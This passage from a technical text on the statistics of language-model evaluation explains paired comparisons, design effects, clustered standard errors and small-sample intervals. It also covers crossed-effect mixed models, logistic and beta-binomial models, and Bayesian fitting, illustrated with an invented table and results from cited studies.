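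When the comparison is between two models instead of a treatment and a control, the difficulty they share cancels in the same way, but tasks that suit one model better than the other still add error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which covers benchmarks where a language model grades the answers, separates relative from absolute error on this basis. Relative error is the error in a comparison on shared tasks. Absolute error includes all the variation in task difficulty and matters when comparing one score with a fixed standard, such as a pass mark of 80%.

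How much pairing helps depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of scores. If both sets have variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, compared with $2\sigma^2$ for models tested on separate tasks. Pairing therefore reduces the number of tasks needed to detect a given gap by a factor of $1/(1-\rho)$. In 40 comparisons between small open models, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that pairing reduced the number of tasks needed by a median factor of 2.15. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and arrived at a similar rule of thumb, that on many benchmarks the variance of a paired difference is about as large as the variance of one model's score.

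Wang's example compares two models that each solve about half of the 164 Python problems in HumanEval. The gap between their scores must reach 11 points to be significant at the 5% level without pairing, but 8 points are enough with pairing, and 2 to 4 can be enough if each model also makes many attempts at each problem.

Pairing does not always change the conclusion. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six open models on the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice exam MMLU. In a single test of whether all six were equally good, pairing lowered the p-value from 0.013 to 0.0005. But when the models were compared two at a time, the number of significant differences was five out of 15 both with and without pairing.

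### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation expresses the task problem as a single number. For the paired differences in one table, with negligible variation between models, it is

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_c^2},$$

the share of the total variance that lies between tasks. If each task has $k$ cells, the variance of a task mean is $\sigma_a^2+\sigma_c^2/k$. Write $\sigma^2$ for the total variance, $\sigma_a^2+\sigma_c^2$, and the same quantity becomes

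$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\bigl[1+(k-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the design effect, which survey statisticians have used since the 1960s. It is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance, compared with the same number of independent observations. The interval's width is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. For example, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that a design effect of 1.5 makes an interval about 22% wider.

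In the invented table, the intraclass correlation is $5.74/6.49$, or 0.88. With four cells per task, the design effect is about 3.7, so the 32 cells give about as much information as nine independent ones. The same formula gave the number of effectively independent models.

Repeated attempts at one task also form a cluster. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office agents in simulated workspaces, the intraclass correlation between attempts was 0.48, so five attempts at one task provide as much information as 1.7 attempts at different tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) ran search agents 64 times on each question of GAIA. The intraclass correlation was 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest level and 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest, where GPT-4o answered 6.6% correctly. By the design effect, 64 attempts provide as much information as 1.3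 independent ones in the first case and 3.2 in the second.

Mustahsan and colleagues first give a standard error for accuracy whose formula divides by the total number of attempts, as if all attempts were independent. With 64 attempts per question and an intraclass correlation of 0.774, this standard error is about seven times too small for conclusions about new questions. They later split the variance correctly into a part that shrinks only with more questions and a part that also shrinks with more attempts per question.

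Very large clusters can make an average effect much more uncertain even when the correlation inside them is tiny. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, or about 859 per subject. Kotawala computed the intraclass correlation of the paired differences between neighbours in the ranking for the top ten models on one leaderboard. The median was 0.001, which gives a design effect of 1.88. For the models in fourth and fifth place, the correlation was 0.036, because a few subjects accounted for most of the gap between them. The design effect was 31.5, so the 12,032 questions gave about as much information as 380 independent ones. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to detect the gap of 6.6 points with a probability of 80%. After correcting for clustering, the comparison needs 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

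Fourteen subjects give only a rough estimate of an intraclass correlation, but when Kotawala assigned the questions to random groups, the effect disappeared, as it should. The correction is necessary only if the conclusion is meant to extend to subjects outside the 14.

An analyst has to compute the intraclass correlation from the quantity that the conclusion is about. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses the paired differences, as Kotawala does, because the correlation between raw scores includes the task difficulty that pairing removes. *Who Gets Named* (2026) studies when language models name individual people in their answers, using 2,400 responses, 20 for each prompt, with an intraclass correlation of 0.258. The design effect is 5.9, so for comparisons between different prompts the responses carry only as much information as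 407 independent ones. The same correction would lower the estimated precision of comparisons between models, but those comparisons are more precise because all the models received the same prompts.

### Miller's standard errors

Statistical analysis of language model evaluations usually starts from the formulas that Miller published in 2024. For two models on the same $n$ independent questions, let $d_i$ be the difference between their scores on question $i$, and let $\bar d$ be the average difference. The paired standard error of $\bar d$ is given by the formula for independent task scores, with $d_i$ in place of $s_i$.

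The invented table has four differences per task instead of one. Averaging the four within each task and then applying this formula gives 0.86, the same value as in the test on task means.

When questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage of text, Miller adds up the deviations within each group $c$ before squaring:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\Bigl(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Bigr)^2}.$$

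If the deviations in a group tend to have the same sign, their sum is large and so is the standard error. If they are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the standard error is close to the one for independent questions. The same formula works if one model's scores replace the differences. Unlike the design effect, it does not require groups to have equal sizes or the same correlation.

Miller applied the clustered formula to scores of Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, where each of 250 school maths problems appears in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage. In simulations with 250 groups, Mandujano Reyes found ratios between 1.4 and 2.1, which rose with group size and with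 the correlation within groups.

Standard errors can change which model appears better, as an invented example in Miller's paper shows. A model called Galleon beats another called Dreadnought by 2.5 points on MATH, a test with 5,000 questions, but loses by 3.1 points on HumanEval and 2.7 points on MGSM. The paired standard errors are 0.7, 2.1 and 1.7 points respectively, so only Galleon's win on MATH is statistically significant.

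Miller's formulas compare two models at a time, but a leaderboard contains many pairs. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 questions and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. In 19% of the simulations, at least one test wrongly found a difference. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. It reduced the share of simulations with a false difference to 4%. Among the six real models, three of the five significant differences remained significant after the correction.

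### Small samples

The multiplier of 1.96 in Miller's 95% intervals comes from the normal distribution. The central limit theorem justifies this for large samples because the distribution of an average of independent observations approaches a normal one as their number grows, whatever the distribution of single scores. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many current benchmarks are too small for this approximation. Tasks that need expert labels are expensive, and AIME, a mathematics competition used as a benchmark, has only 15 problems.

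Their simplest example is a model that answers every question correctly. The estimated standard error and the width of the interval are then both zero, even with only 20 questions. For a model that is nearly always right, the interval can extend above 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated pass/fail results with known true accuracies to measure how often each kind of interval contains the true value. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 data sets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The standard 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Intervals from Miller's clustered and paired formulas also fell short of 95% in small samples, as did bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data.

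For the accuracy of a single model, Bowyer and colleagues recommend one of two replacements. The Wilson score interval contains every accuracy $\theta$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error computed from $\theta$ rather than from the data. The Bayesian method first assumes that all accuracies are equally likely. Given $S$ correct answers to $N$ questions, the accuracy then follows a $\mathrm{Beta}(1+S,\,1+N-S)$ distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100% and the Bayesian one from 84% to 99.9%. For clustered questions and paired comparisons, they built larger Bayesian models, which were the only methods in those simulations with the right coverage at every sample size.

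The Bayesian intervals did well partly because of how the simulations were designed. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes, which guarantees that a 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time on average. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but they generally contained the true value at least as often as the standard intervals did.

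The shortfall at 100 questions is also modest, with the interval missing the true value 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The 7.5% is an average that includes models which are almost always right or almost always wrong, and the normal approximation is worst for those models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* calls the approximation "unremarkable" from about 20 tasks upward and recommends the t distribution below that. Bowyer and colleagues set no exact threshold, because the number of tasks needed depends on the data.

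The choice of method also matters in the invented table, because it has only eight tasks. Miller's clustered formula, applied to the 32 cells with tasks as clusters, gives a standard error of 0.81 instead of 0.86 because it does not correct for a small number of clusters. Multiplying by 1.96 gives an interval from −3 to 28 points, while the t-test on task means gives −8 to 33. Neither method can be replaced by the Wilson interval, which applies to a single pass rate, or by the paired Bayesian model, which covers two models with one pass/fail answer per question. Bowyer and colleagues mention that one could extend their approach to a model with separate levels for models and tasks.

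The t distribution corrects for having few tasks, but it still assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed across samples. This assumption fails for small samples from the population in the discussion of the average null, where one task in ten gains a lot, the others lose a little and the true average is zero. If the losses are all equal, 43% of samples of eight tasks contain no task that gains. All eight differences are then identical, and the interval shrinks to a point below zero. As a result, a nominal 95% t-interval would contain the true average only 57% of the time. No formula can estimate a rare, large effect from a sample that does not include it. With 50 tasks, only about one sample in 200 would contain no task that gains.

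## Mixed models with crossed effects for tasks and models

A t-test on task means is enough when the table has no missing scores and the evaluator wants only a single average. But many tables have gaps or pass/fail scores, and evaluators often want to know how much an effect varies between tasks and between models. A mixed model, which is a regression with both fixed and random effects, can handle all of this. Psycholinguists increasingly use mixed models instead of separate $F_1$ and $F_2$ tests. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, explained the method for experiments in which every participant sees every item.

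### Random intercepts and random slopes

Analysts often write mixed models in the notation of the R package lme4. The data need one row per score, with columns for the task, the model and the treatment condition. The simplest regression is `score ~ treatment`, which estimates a fixed treatment effect and treats all rows as independent. Differences in task difficulty then count as noise.

The next step adds a random intercept for each task and each model:

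`score ~ treatment + (1 | task) + (1 | model)`

Let $y_{ijx}$ be the score of model $j$ on task $i$, with $x=1$ under treatment and $x=0$ under control. The formula stands for

$$y_{ijx}=\mu+\beta x+A_i+B_j+\varepsilon_{ijx},$$

where $A_i$ is the easiness of the task, $B_j$ the ability of the model and $\varepsilon_{ijx}$ the error. Some models also suit some tasks unusually well or badly under both conditions. The term `(1 | task:model)` gives each cell an intercept $C_{ij}$ for this.

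So far the treatment effect $\beta$ is the same everywhere. Random slopes let it vary:

`score ~ treatment + (1 + treatment | task) + (1 + treatment | model) + (1 | task:model)`

$$y_{ijx}=\mu+A_i+B_j+C_{ij}+(\beta+a_i+b_j)\,x+\varepsilon_{ijx}.$$

Subtracting control from treatment leaves $\beta+a_i+b_j$ plus a difference of two errors, the decomposition used in the variance formula. The lme4 formula also includes correlations between intercepts and slopes, since tasks that are easy without the scaffold may have less room to gain. Writing `||` instead of `|` omits these correlations.

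Giving every combination of task and condition its own intercept, with `(1 | task:treatment)`, also lets effects vary and suits studies with many conditions. Hardy and colleagues used such intercepts for 29,923 pass/fail results from 54 models and 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. One of their terms allows a particular model and scaffold to work well together on a particular benchmark.

### What an intercept-only model leaves out

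Random intercepts absorb difficulty and ability, so a model with intercepts for tasks and models can look like a complete treatment of the dependence in the table. But in a full table, difficulty and ability cancel from the treatment effect anyway. The variation in the effect itself does not cancel, and without slopes it ends up in the error term, which the program divides by the number of cells. The squared standard error comes out as roughly

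$$\frac{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_c^2}{nm}\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\frac{\sigma_a^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_c^2}{nm}.$$

For the invented table, a fit with intercepts for tasks, models and cells but no slopes gives a standard error of 0.43, the same as the t-test on 32 cells, instead of the correct 0.86. With a thousand models like these four, the fit's standard error would fall to about 0.03, although the correct value would hardly change.

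The problem arises only when a task has several scores per condition. If two language models each answer every question once, there is one difference per question. The error term then contains $\sigma_a^2$, and the program correctly divides it by the number of questions.

Mixed models with only random intercepts are common in research on language models. *FORCE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on corporate finance, compares providers using fixed effects for provider, task type, and their interaction, and a random intercept for each question. The random intercepts keep differences in question difficulty out of the comparison. But if each provider runs several times on a question, the mixed model treats the runs as independent evidence about which provider is better. The example code in Lin's guide for psychologists also has only random intercepts. Lin advises adding random slopes if the condition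 varies within items, as it does whenever every task appears under both treatment and control.

An analysis may need random slopes even when the intercept variances are small. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation sway the judgments of 12 models, intercepts for models accounted for only 2.6% of the variance and intercepts for items for 6.6%. Those shares don't measure how much the swaying effect differs from item to item. *AMEL* also used ordinary regressions with standard errors clustered by item and by model, which account for such differences.

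*DEPART* (2026), which compares seven models in 54 languages, shows why the slopes can be interesting in themselves. It gives each model its own slope for "fertility", a measure of how the model's tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces) handles a language. Tokenizers from different families penalise different languages, and the opposing slopes average to almost nothing, so a single fixed effect would have suggested that fertility hardly matters.

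### The invented table by analysis of variance

In a full table, the variances of the slopes can be calculated by hand from the paired differences. Analysis of variance splits the total sum of squares, here 184, into parts for tasks, models and the remainder. The task part, for example, is four times the sum of squared deviations of the task means from 1.25. Dividing each part by its degrees of freedom gives a mean square.

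| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 166 | 7 | 23.71 | $4\sigma_a^2+\sigma_c^2$ |
| Model | 0.25 | 3 | 0.083 | $8\sigma_b^2+\sigma_c^2$ |
| Residual | 17.75 | 21 | 0.845 | $\sigma_c^2$ |

Setting each mean square equal to its expected value gives the estimates. The task variance is $(23.71-0.845)/4=5.72$. The model variance is $(0.083-0.845)/8=-0.095$, which is impossible for a variance. It comes out negative because the four model means lie closer together than the noise in the cells would normally allow. The usual remedy is to set it to zero, which removes the model term from the variance formula:

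$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{5.72}{8}+\frac{0.845}{32}}=0.86.$$

This exactly equals the standard error from the t-test on task means, because both calculations reduce to the square root of the task mean square divided by 32.

Baayen and colleagues point out that matching mean squares to their expected values becomes very laborious when data are unbalanced. Modern software uses restricted maximum likelihood (REML) instead. Ordinary maximum likelihood finds the values that make the observed data most probable, but it tends to underestimate variances because it treats the estimated average as the true one, much like dividing a sum of squares by $n$ instead of $n-1$. REML avoids this by using only the part of the data that does not depend on the fixed effects. In the invented table, maximum likelihood gives a task variance of 5.0 and a standard error of 0.81, the same standard error as Miller's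 clustered formula. REML gives 5.74 and 0.86.

The REML estimates differ slightly from those in the table above because REML does not allow negative variances. It sets the model variance to zero and then re-estimates the other two, which changes the task variance from 5.72 to 5.74 and the residual variance from 0.845 to 0.75.

### Singular fits and small numbers of models

When lme4 estimates a variance as zero, or a correlation as exactly 1 or −1, it warns of a "singular fit". The warning means that the data don't support a separate estimate of that quantity, but the true variance may still be above zero. For example, if the true effect of the scaffold varied between models with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the residual variance was 0.845, lme4 would still estimate the model variance as zero in about 17% of evaluations with four models and eight tasks. If all the models gained equally,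 it would do so in about 59%. A zero estimate from four models is therefore weak evidence that models respond alike.

In the invented table, the uncertainty about $\sigma_b$ hardly affects the standard error of the average, because most of that error comes from the tasks. A standard deviation of 5 points between models would raise the standard error from 0.86 to 0.90. The uncertainty matters much more for predicting how the next model will respond.

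A singular fit can also miss variation that is known to exist. In a first version of a simulation, Mandujano Reyes generated pass/fail scores with weak clustering and fitted a random-intercept model. The fit estimated the variances of both random effects as zero, which reduced the model to an ordinary regression.

*Towards Robust Comparisons of NLP Models* (Sanchez Carmona, Jiang and Dong, 2025) also covers only four models, using 5,154 training runs of biomedical language models on 13 datasets. The analysis included random intercepts for models, datasets and combinations of the two. The estimated variances were 9.79 for models, 70.86 for datasets and 19.81 for the combinations. The variance for models corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 points, but with four models the true standard deviation could plausibly be anything from 2 to 12.

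The paper's main finding is that BioLinkBERT leads its closest rival by 0.33 points, not the 2.23 points on a public leaderboard. But the standard error of the 0.33 is 1.38, so a 95% interval runs from about −2.4 to 3.0, which includes both zero and the leaderboard's figure. The analysis shows that the lead is uncertain, but it does not establish that the lead is only about a seventh of the reported size.

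### Shrinkage

A mixed model also produces estimates for single tasks and models. It pulls each one toward the overall average, and pulls harder when the data behind it are noisy. This is called shrinkage. For the mean effect on a task with $m$ cells, the fit keeps a fraction

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_c^2/m}$$

of the task's distance from the average. In the invented table the fraction is 0.97, so the estimated gain on T1 moves only from 6 to 5.85. For models, the estimated variance is zero and so is the fraction, which means that all four models get the same estimate of 1.25.

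Shrinkage makes extreme results more believable on average, which helps when evaluators pick out the tasks that gained most. It is less suitable for reporting the results of named models, because it pulls the estimate for a model that really is different toward the estimates for the others.

### Degrees of freedom

A t-test also needs degrees of freedom, which often have no exact value in a mixed model. Baayen and colleagues note that one commercial program offered six ways to calculate them, none "correct", and that lme4 omits p-values for this reason. The add-on package lmerTest approximates the degrees of freedom.

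Satterthwaite's method asks how variable the squared standard error $V$ is and finds the t distribution whose variance estimate would be equally variable:

$$\mathrm{df}=\frac{2V^2}{\mathrm{Var}(V)}.$$

In the invented table, $V$ is the task mean square divided by 32. A mean square with 7 degrees of freedom has a variance of 2/7 times the square of its expected value, so the formula gives 7, as in the t-test on task means. If the variation between models dominated the error, the result would be close to 3. The Kenward-Roger method also corrects the standard error, which tends to be too small in small samples.

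The degrees of freedom depend on which random effects the analyst includes. *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs* (Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno, 2025) tests whether three multilingual models detect sexism better in English than in Spanish tweets. Its mixed model had a random intercept for each model but no random slope for language, and Satterthwaite's method gave 22 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.011. Its repeated-measures analysis of variance, which estimates error from how much the language gap varies between the three models, had only 2 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.045. Both results are significant, but only the second accounts for generalizing to a population of models from a sample of three.

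The mixed model handled missing data better. When the researchers deleted 10% of the scores at random, it still detected the language effect in 95% of trials, while the analysis of variance failed with only 5% missing.

Software can also skip the correction without the user noticing. The R package emmeans, which compares averages from a fitted model, uses the normal distribution by default when the data have more than 3,000 rows. This is harmless with 1,497 tasks. But an evaluation with eight tasks, four models, two conditions and 50 attempts per combination has 3,200 rows, and the test would still depend on only eight tasks.

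### How many random effects to include

Baayen and colleagues treated the choice of random effects as an empirical question. Their first example uses constructed data in which three participants respond to three words under two conditions. One condition is 19 milliseconds faster, and the size of this effect varies between participants. The fit with random slopes estimated the correlation between intercept and slope as −1.00, but the value in the constructed data was −0.71. They took this as a sign that the model was too complex.

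They then used a likelihood ratio test, which checks whether extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would. The p-value was 0.23, so they dropped the slopes. This reduced the standard error of the effect from 8.3 to 5.5 milliseconds and changed the t-value from −2.3 to −3.4. But they had built the slopes into the data, and the test could not detect them with so few participants. Such tests also favor the simpler model because, as the paper mentions, a variance cannot be negative, which makes the usual p-value for it too large.

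In *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) argued that researchers testing a hypothesis should include every random effect that the design justifies. They called this the "maximal" structure and recommended simplifying it only if the fit fails to converge. In their simulations, maximal models generalised best. Barr (2013) added in a follow-up, *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, that a random slope needs repeated observations. With only one observation per unit in each condition, the model cannot separate the slope's variance from the error.

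Bates, Kliegl and colleagues, including Baayen, replied in *Parsimonious Mixed Models* (2015) that when a maximal model fails to converge, the cause is usually that the model is too complex for the data, not that the software is at fault. They added that even a fit that does converge can be uninterpretable.

Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, measured how much statistical power is lost by fitting every random effect the design allows. They simulated experiments with 50 participants and 20 items, including a case where the effect did not vary between participants or items.

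| Random effects | False positives (intended rate 5%) | True effect detected |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepts only | 5.1% | 45.5% |
| Maximal | 3.0% | 36.4% |

One recommended procedure starts with the maximal model and removes terms as long as the fit does not get much worse. It removes a term only if the test of the change in fit gives a p-value above 0.2, instead of the usual 0.05, so it keeps more terms. Over a range of slope sizes, this procedure had a false-positive rate similar to that of the maximal model and more power when slopes were small. Its proponents don't want it treated as a new dogma.

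The case for keeping task slopes is stronger for evaluations than these simulations might suggest. The largest slope variance Matuschek and colleagues tried was 8% of the noise variance in a paired difference, whereas the task variance in the invented table is nearly eight times the noise variance. Averaging ten attempts per cell removes much of the noise but leaves the differences between tasks.

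The complexity objection is also weaker here. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) calculates that a maximal model can need 90 parameters with three experimental factors, but considers such a model usable with one factor. An evaluation with a single treatment needs only two variances and a correlation for tasks, and the same for models. If the fit is singular, a sensible order is to drop the correlations first and then the model slope, in which case each model's effect should be reported separately. The task slope should stay unless there are good reasons to think the treatment works equally on all tasks, because the standard error of the average effect depends mostly on it.

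### Six models on MMLU-Pro

Mandujano Reyes's comparison of six open models shows a different mistake in the choice of random effects, one that makes standard errors too large. Each model answered each of the 1,497 questions once. The language models are fixed effects because the aim was to rank these six.

The first version of the mixed model had a random intercept for subject only. The standard error of a difference between two models was 0.0157, or 1.57 points, about the same as if each model had answered its own set of questions. A second version added an intercept for each question:

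`score ~ model + (1 | subject) + (1 | subject:question)`

Adding question intercepts lowered the standard error to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from a typical paired test. With $n$ questions and a residual variance $s^2$, the standard error is $\sqrt{2s^2/n}$. The first version of the model left differences in difficulty between questions of the same subject in the residual variance, which was 0.1834. The question intercepts accounted for those differences and lowered the residual variance to 0.1265. If the standard error from a mixed model is close to the unpaired one, the model formula probably lacks the term that links scores on the same task.

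The mixed model uses one residual variance for all pairs of models, while a paired test estimates a separate error for each pair. These errors ranged from 0.0113, for two versions of Yi-6B that probably answer similarly, to 0.0140. Neither analysis accounts for a model being relatively stronger in some subjects than in others. The subject intercept shifts all six models equally, so it cancels out of every comparison. Generalising to new subjects would require another term, `(1 | subject:model)`, and Kotawala's results on neighbouring models in a ranking show that this can matter a great deal.

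### Correcting for many comparisons

The 19% in Mandujano Reyes's simulation of four equally good models is a family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive among several tests. Six independent tests would have given $1-0.95^6$, or about 27%. The simulated rate is lower because the tests share models, so their errors tend to occur together. A single test of whether all four models are equal had a false positive rate of 5.2%.

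Holm's correction controls the family-wise error rate as strictly as Bonferroni's but rejects at least as many hypotheses. The analyst sorts the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with $0.05/K$, the second with $0.05/(K-1)$, and so on, and rejects hypotheses until a p-value exceeds its threshold. For 15 pairs, the first three thresholds are 0.0033, 0.0036 and 0.0038.

On the MMLU-Pro data, the same three differences are significant in the paired tests whether Holm's or Bonferroni's correction is used. For the third, between Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B, the mixed model gave a p-value of 0.0034, just above Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes presents this as a borderline case in which the conclusion depends on the procedure. The p-value is below Holm's third threshold, however, so the two analyses agree on all three pairs under Holm's correction.

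Benito-Santos and colleagues warn that applying such corrections mechanically makes researchers miss real effects. They recommend fitting a single mixed model where possible instead of running many separate tests. A single model reduces the number of tests, but the multiple-comparisons problem remains if the analyst then compares every pair.

### Pass/fail scores

The models so far treat scores as numbers with roughly normal errors. When each row is a single pass or fail, a logistic mixed model is the natural alternative. It puts the same terms on the scale of log-odds, where $p$ is the probability of success:

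$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\mu+A_i+B_j+C_{ij}+(\beta+a_i+b_j)\,x.$$

Without the treatment and the cell intercepts, only the task and model terms remain, which gives the Rasch model from item response theory. Educational testers use this theory to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Here $B_j$ is the ability of language model $j$, and $-A_i$ is the difficulty of task $i$. NIST's GLMM belongs to the same family.

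A common extension multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by a "discrimination" parameter for each task, because some tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming in a game engine, uses this extension and also groups models by provider, so that the abilities of models from the same company can be correlated.

A log-odds effect has no fixed size in percentage points. An effect of 1 raises a success rate of 50% to 73%, 90% to 96%, and 2% to 5%. A treatment can therefore have the same log-odds effect on every task but very different effects in percentage points. Whether the effect varies between tasks depends partly on the scale. The invented table counts successes, so it could look somewhat different in log-odds.

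Most readers want to know the average gain in percentage points, and applying the log-odds effect to a typical task gives the wrong answer. Suppose the median task has a success rate of 50%, the effect is 1 on every task, and difficulty has a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds. The median task gains 23 points, but the average gain over all tasks is only about 15, because many tasks are so easy or so hard that the effect barely changes their success rates.

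A correct conversion averages the predicted probabilities over the distribution of the random effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how much language models help novices with biology tasks on a computer, did this by simulation. It used an ordinary regression with clustered standard errors when a mixed model would not fit.

Tasks that no model ever solves, or that every model always solves, cause a further problem. If no model ever solves a task, the data set no upper limit on its difficulty, and the estimate grows without bound. *OpenGameEval* has such tasks, and only the prior (an assumed distribution of plausible values) keeps their estimated difficulty finite. In a mixed model, the normal distribution of the task intercepts also keeps the estimates finite.

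Such a task provides almost no information about $\beta$ in a logistic model, but in percentage points it counts as a gain of zero and lowers the average gain. An evaluator who wants to know how much the benchmark score rises should therefore use percentage points.

With many tasks and scores away from 0% and 100%, the choice between a linear and a logistic model often matters little. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), which studies how task design affects the labels that language models give to text, reports both kinds of regression and lets the effect of each design choice vary by language model. Mandujano Reyes used linear models for right-or-wrong answers and checked the overall result with Friedman's test, which uses only the ranks of the language models on each question. Both gave a p-value of 0.0005. He advises checking for such agreement rather than assuming it.

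### When attempts vary more than expected

If a language model attempts a task $R$ times and succeeds independently each time with probability $p$, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution with variance $Rp(1-p)$. A Rasch model calculates $p$ from only the language model's ability and the task's difficulty, and real results often vary more around its predictions than the binomial variance implies. For example, some language models keep failing a task that their ability suggests they should solve.

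Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, allow for this with a beta-binomial distribution. The probability for each cell is not fixed at $p$ but comes from a beta distribution with mean $p$ and a concentration $\kappa$. The variance becomes

$$Rp(1-p)\left[1+\frac{R-1}{\kappa+1}\right].$$

The bracket is the design effect, with an intraclass correlation of $1/(\kappa+1)$. A small $\kappa$ means that attempts at the same task by the same model tend to succeed or fail together. With $\kappa=4$ and five attempts, the variance is 1.8 times the binomial one. As $\kappa$ grows, the distribution approaches the binomial. The cell intercept $C_{ij}$ serves a similar purpose in a logistic mixed model.

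Buran and Čadek fitted their model to results from AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Toolathlon, which tests agents. It described both sets of results much better than the binomial version did. The ranking of the agents barely changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but the standard approaches substantially underestimated the uncertainty. A leaderboard could therefore rank the agents the same way under both models and still be wrong about which gaps are reliable.

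*HoF-Bench* (2026), in which AI systems try to rediscover known security flaws, found the same pattern. It compared statistical models by how well they predict held-out observations, on a logarithmic scale where higher is better. The beta-binomial Rasch model scored −1,769 and the binomial Rasch model −1,924, a difference of 155 with a standard error of 21. Adding a discrimination parameter for each flaw did not improve the predictions.

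### Bayesian fitting

A Bayesian fit combines the data with a prior for every unknown quantity and returns a distribution of plausible values for each. REML gives a single estimate of the variance between models, and with four models that estimate is often zero. A Bayesian fit has the advantage of averaging over the plausible values of this variance, so the interval for the treatment effect includes the uncertainty about it. The result depends on the prior, however, because four models provide too little information to outweigh it.

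*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework of this type from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends hierarchical models especially for agent evaluations, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars and there may be fewer than 20 results. Its models use partial pooling, the Bayesian counterpart of shrinkage, in which results from one group of tasks inform the estimates for others.

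The first example from Luettgau and colleagues has plenty of data, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet answering 1,257 coding tasks and 6,768 reasoning tasks. Its estimated success rate was 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Ordinary 95% intervals, which extend almost two standard errors to each side of the estimate, are practically identical to these, although Luettgau and colleagues write that ordinary standard errors are much narrower than their intervals and could encourage overconfidence.

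The more important difference is in the overall score. Pooling all 8,025 answers gives about 78%, because most of the tasks are reasoning tasks. The hierarchical model weights the two domains equally, so its overall score is halfway between theirs, as a simple average of the two success rates would be. The example therefore does not test the claim that the method helps when data are scarce.

The prior would matter more with less data. In this example, it assumes that the standard deviation between domains is probably below 0.2 in log-odds, but coding and reasoning differed by about 1.8. Thousands of answers were enough to outweigh that assumption. With only a dozen per domain, the fit might have pulled the two estimates too close together. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the prior before the analysis to see whether the prior implies reasonable results. Repeating the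 analysis with a wider prior is another simple check.

They also propose a rule for showing that two models perform equally well: one model's interval must lie entirely inside the other's. The rule is risky for small samples, because an interval based on few data is wide and can easily contain a narrower one. The interval for the paired difference between the two models is a better basis for such a claim, provided it lies within a margin that the evaluators fixed in advance.

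Bayesian fitting does not correct for missing random slopes. *Analyzing LLM Evaluations* (Kuhn and Couch, 2025) compares three language models on 25 questions about R, with three attempts at each question and three grades (incorrect, partially correct and correct). It fits the same mixed model, whose only random effect is an intercept for each question, by maximum likelihood and by Bayesian methods. The two fits put the advantage of Claude 4 Sonnet over GPT 4.1 at 0.548 and 0.552 in log-odds, with almost identical intervals. The Bayesian fit gives a 92.3% probability that Claude 4 Sonnet is better.

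That sentence is easier to understand than a p-value. But neither fit allows a question to suit one model better than the other, so both count three attempts at one question as three separate pieces of evidence about the difference. If some of the 25 questions did suit one model better, the 92.3% probability is too high for a conclusion about new questions.

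## Sign-flip permutation tests on paired differences

A mixed model's p-value depends on assumptions about the distribution of effects, and often on approximate degrees of freedom. A sign-flip test assumes less, and compares the observed average difference with the averages that result from swapping treatment and control in some of the pairs.

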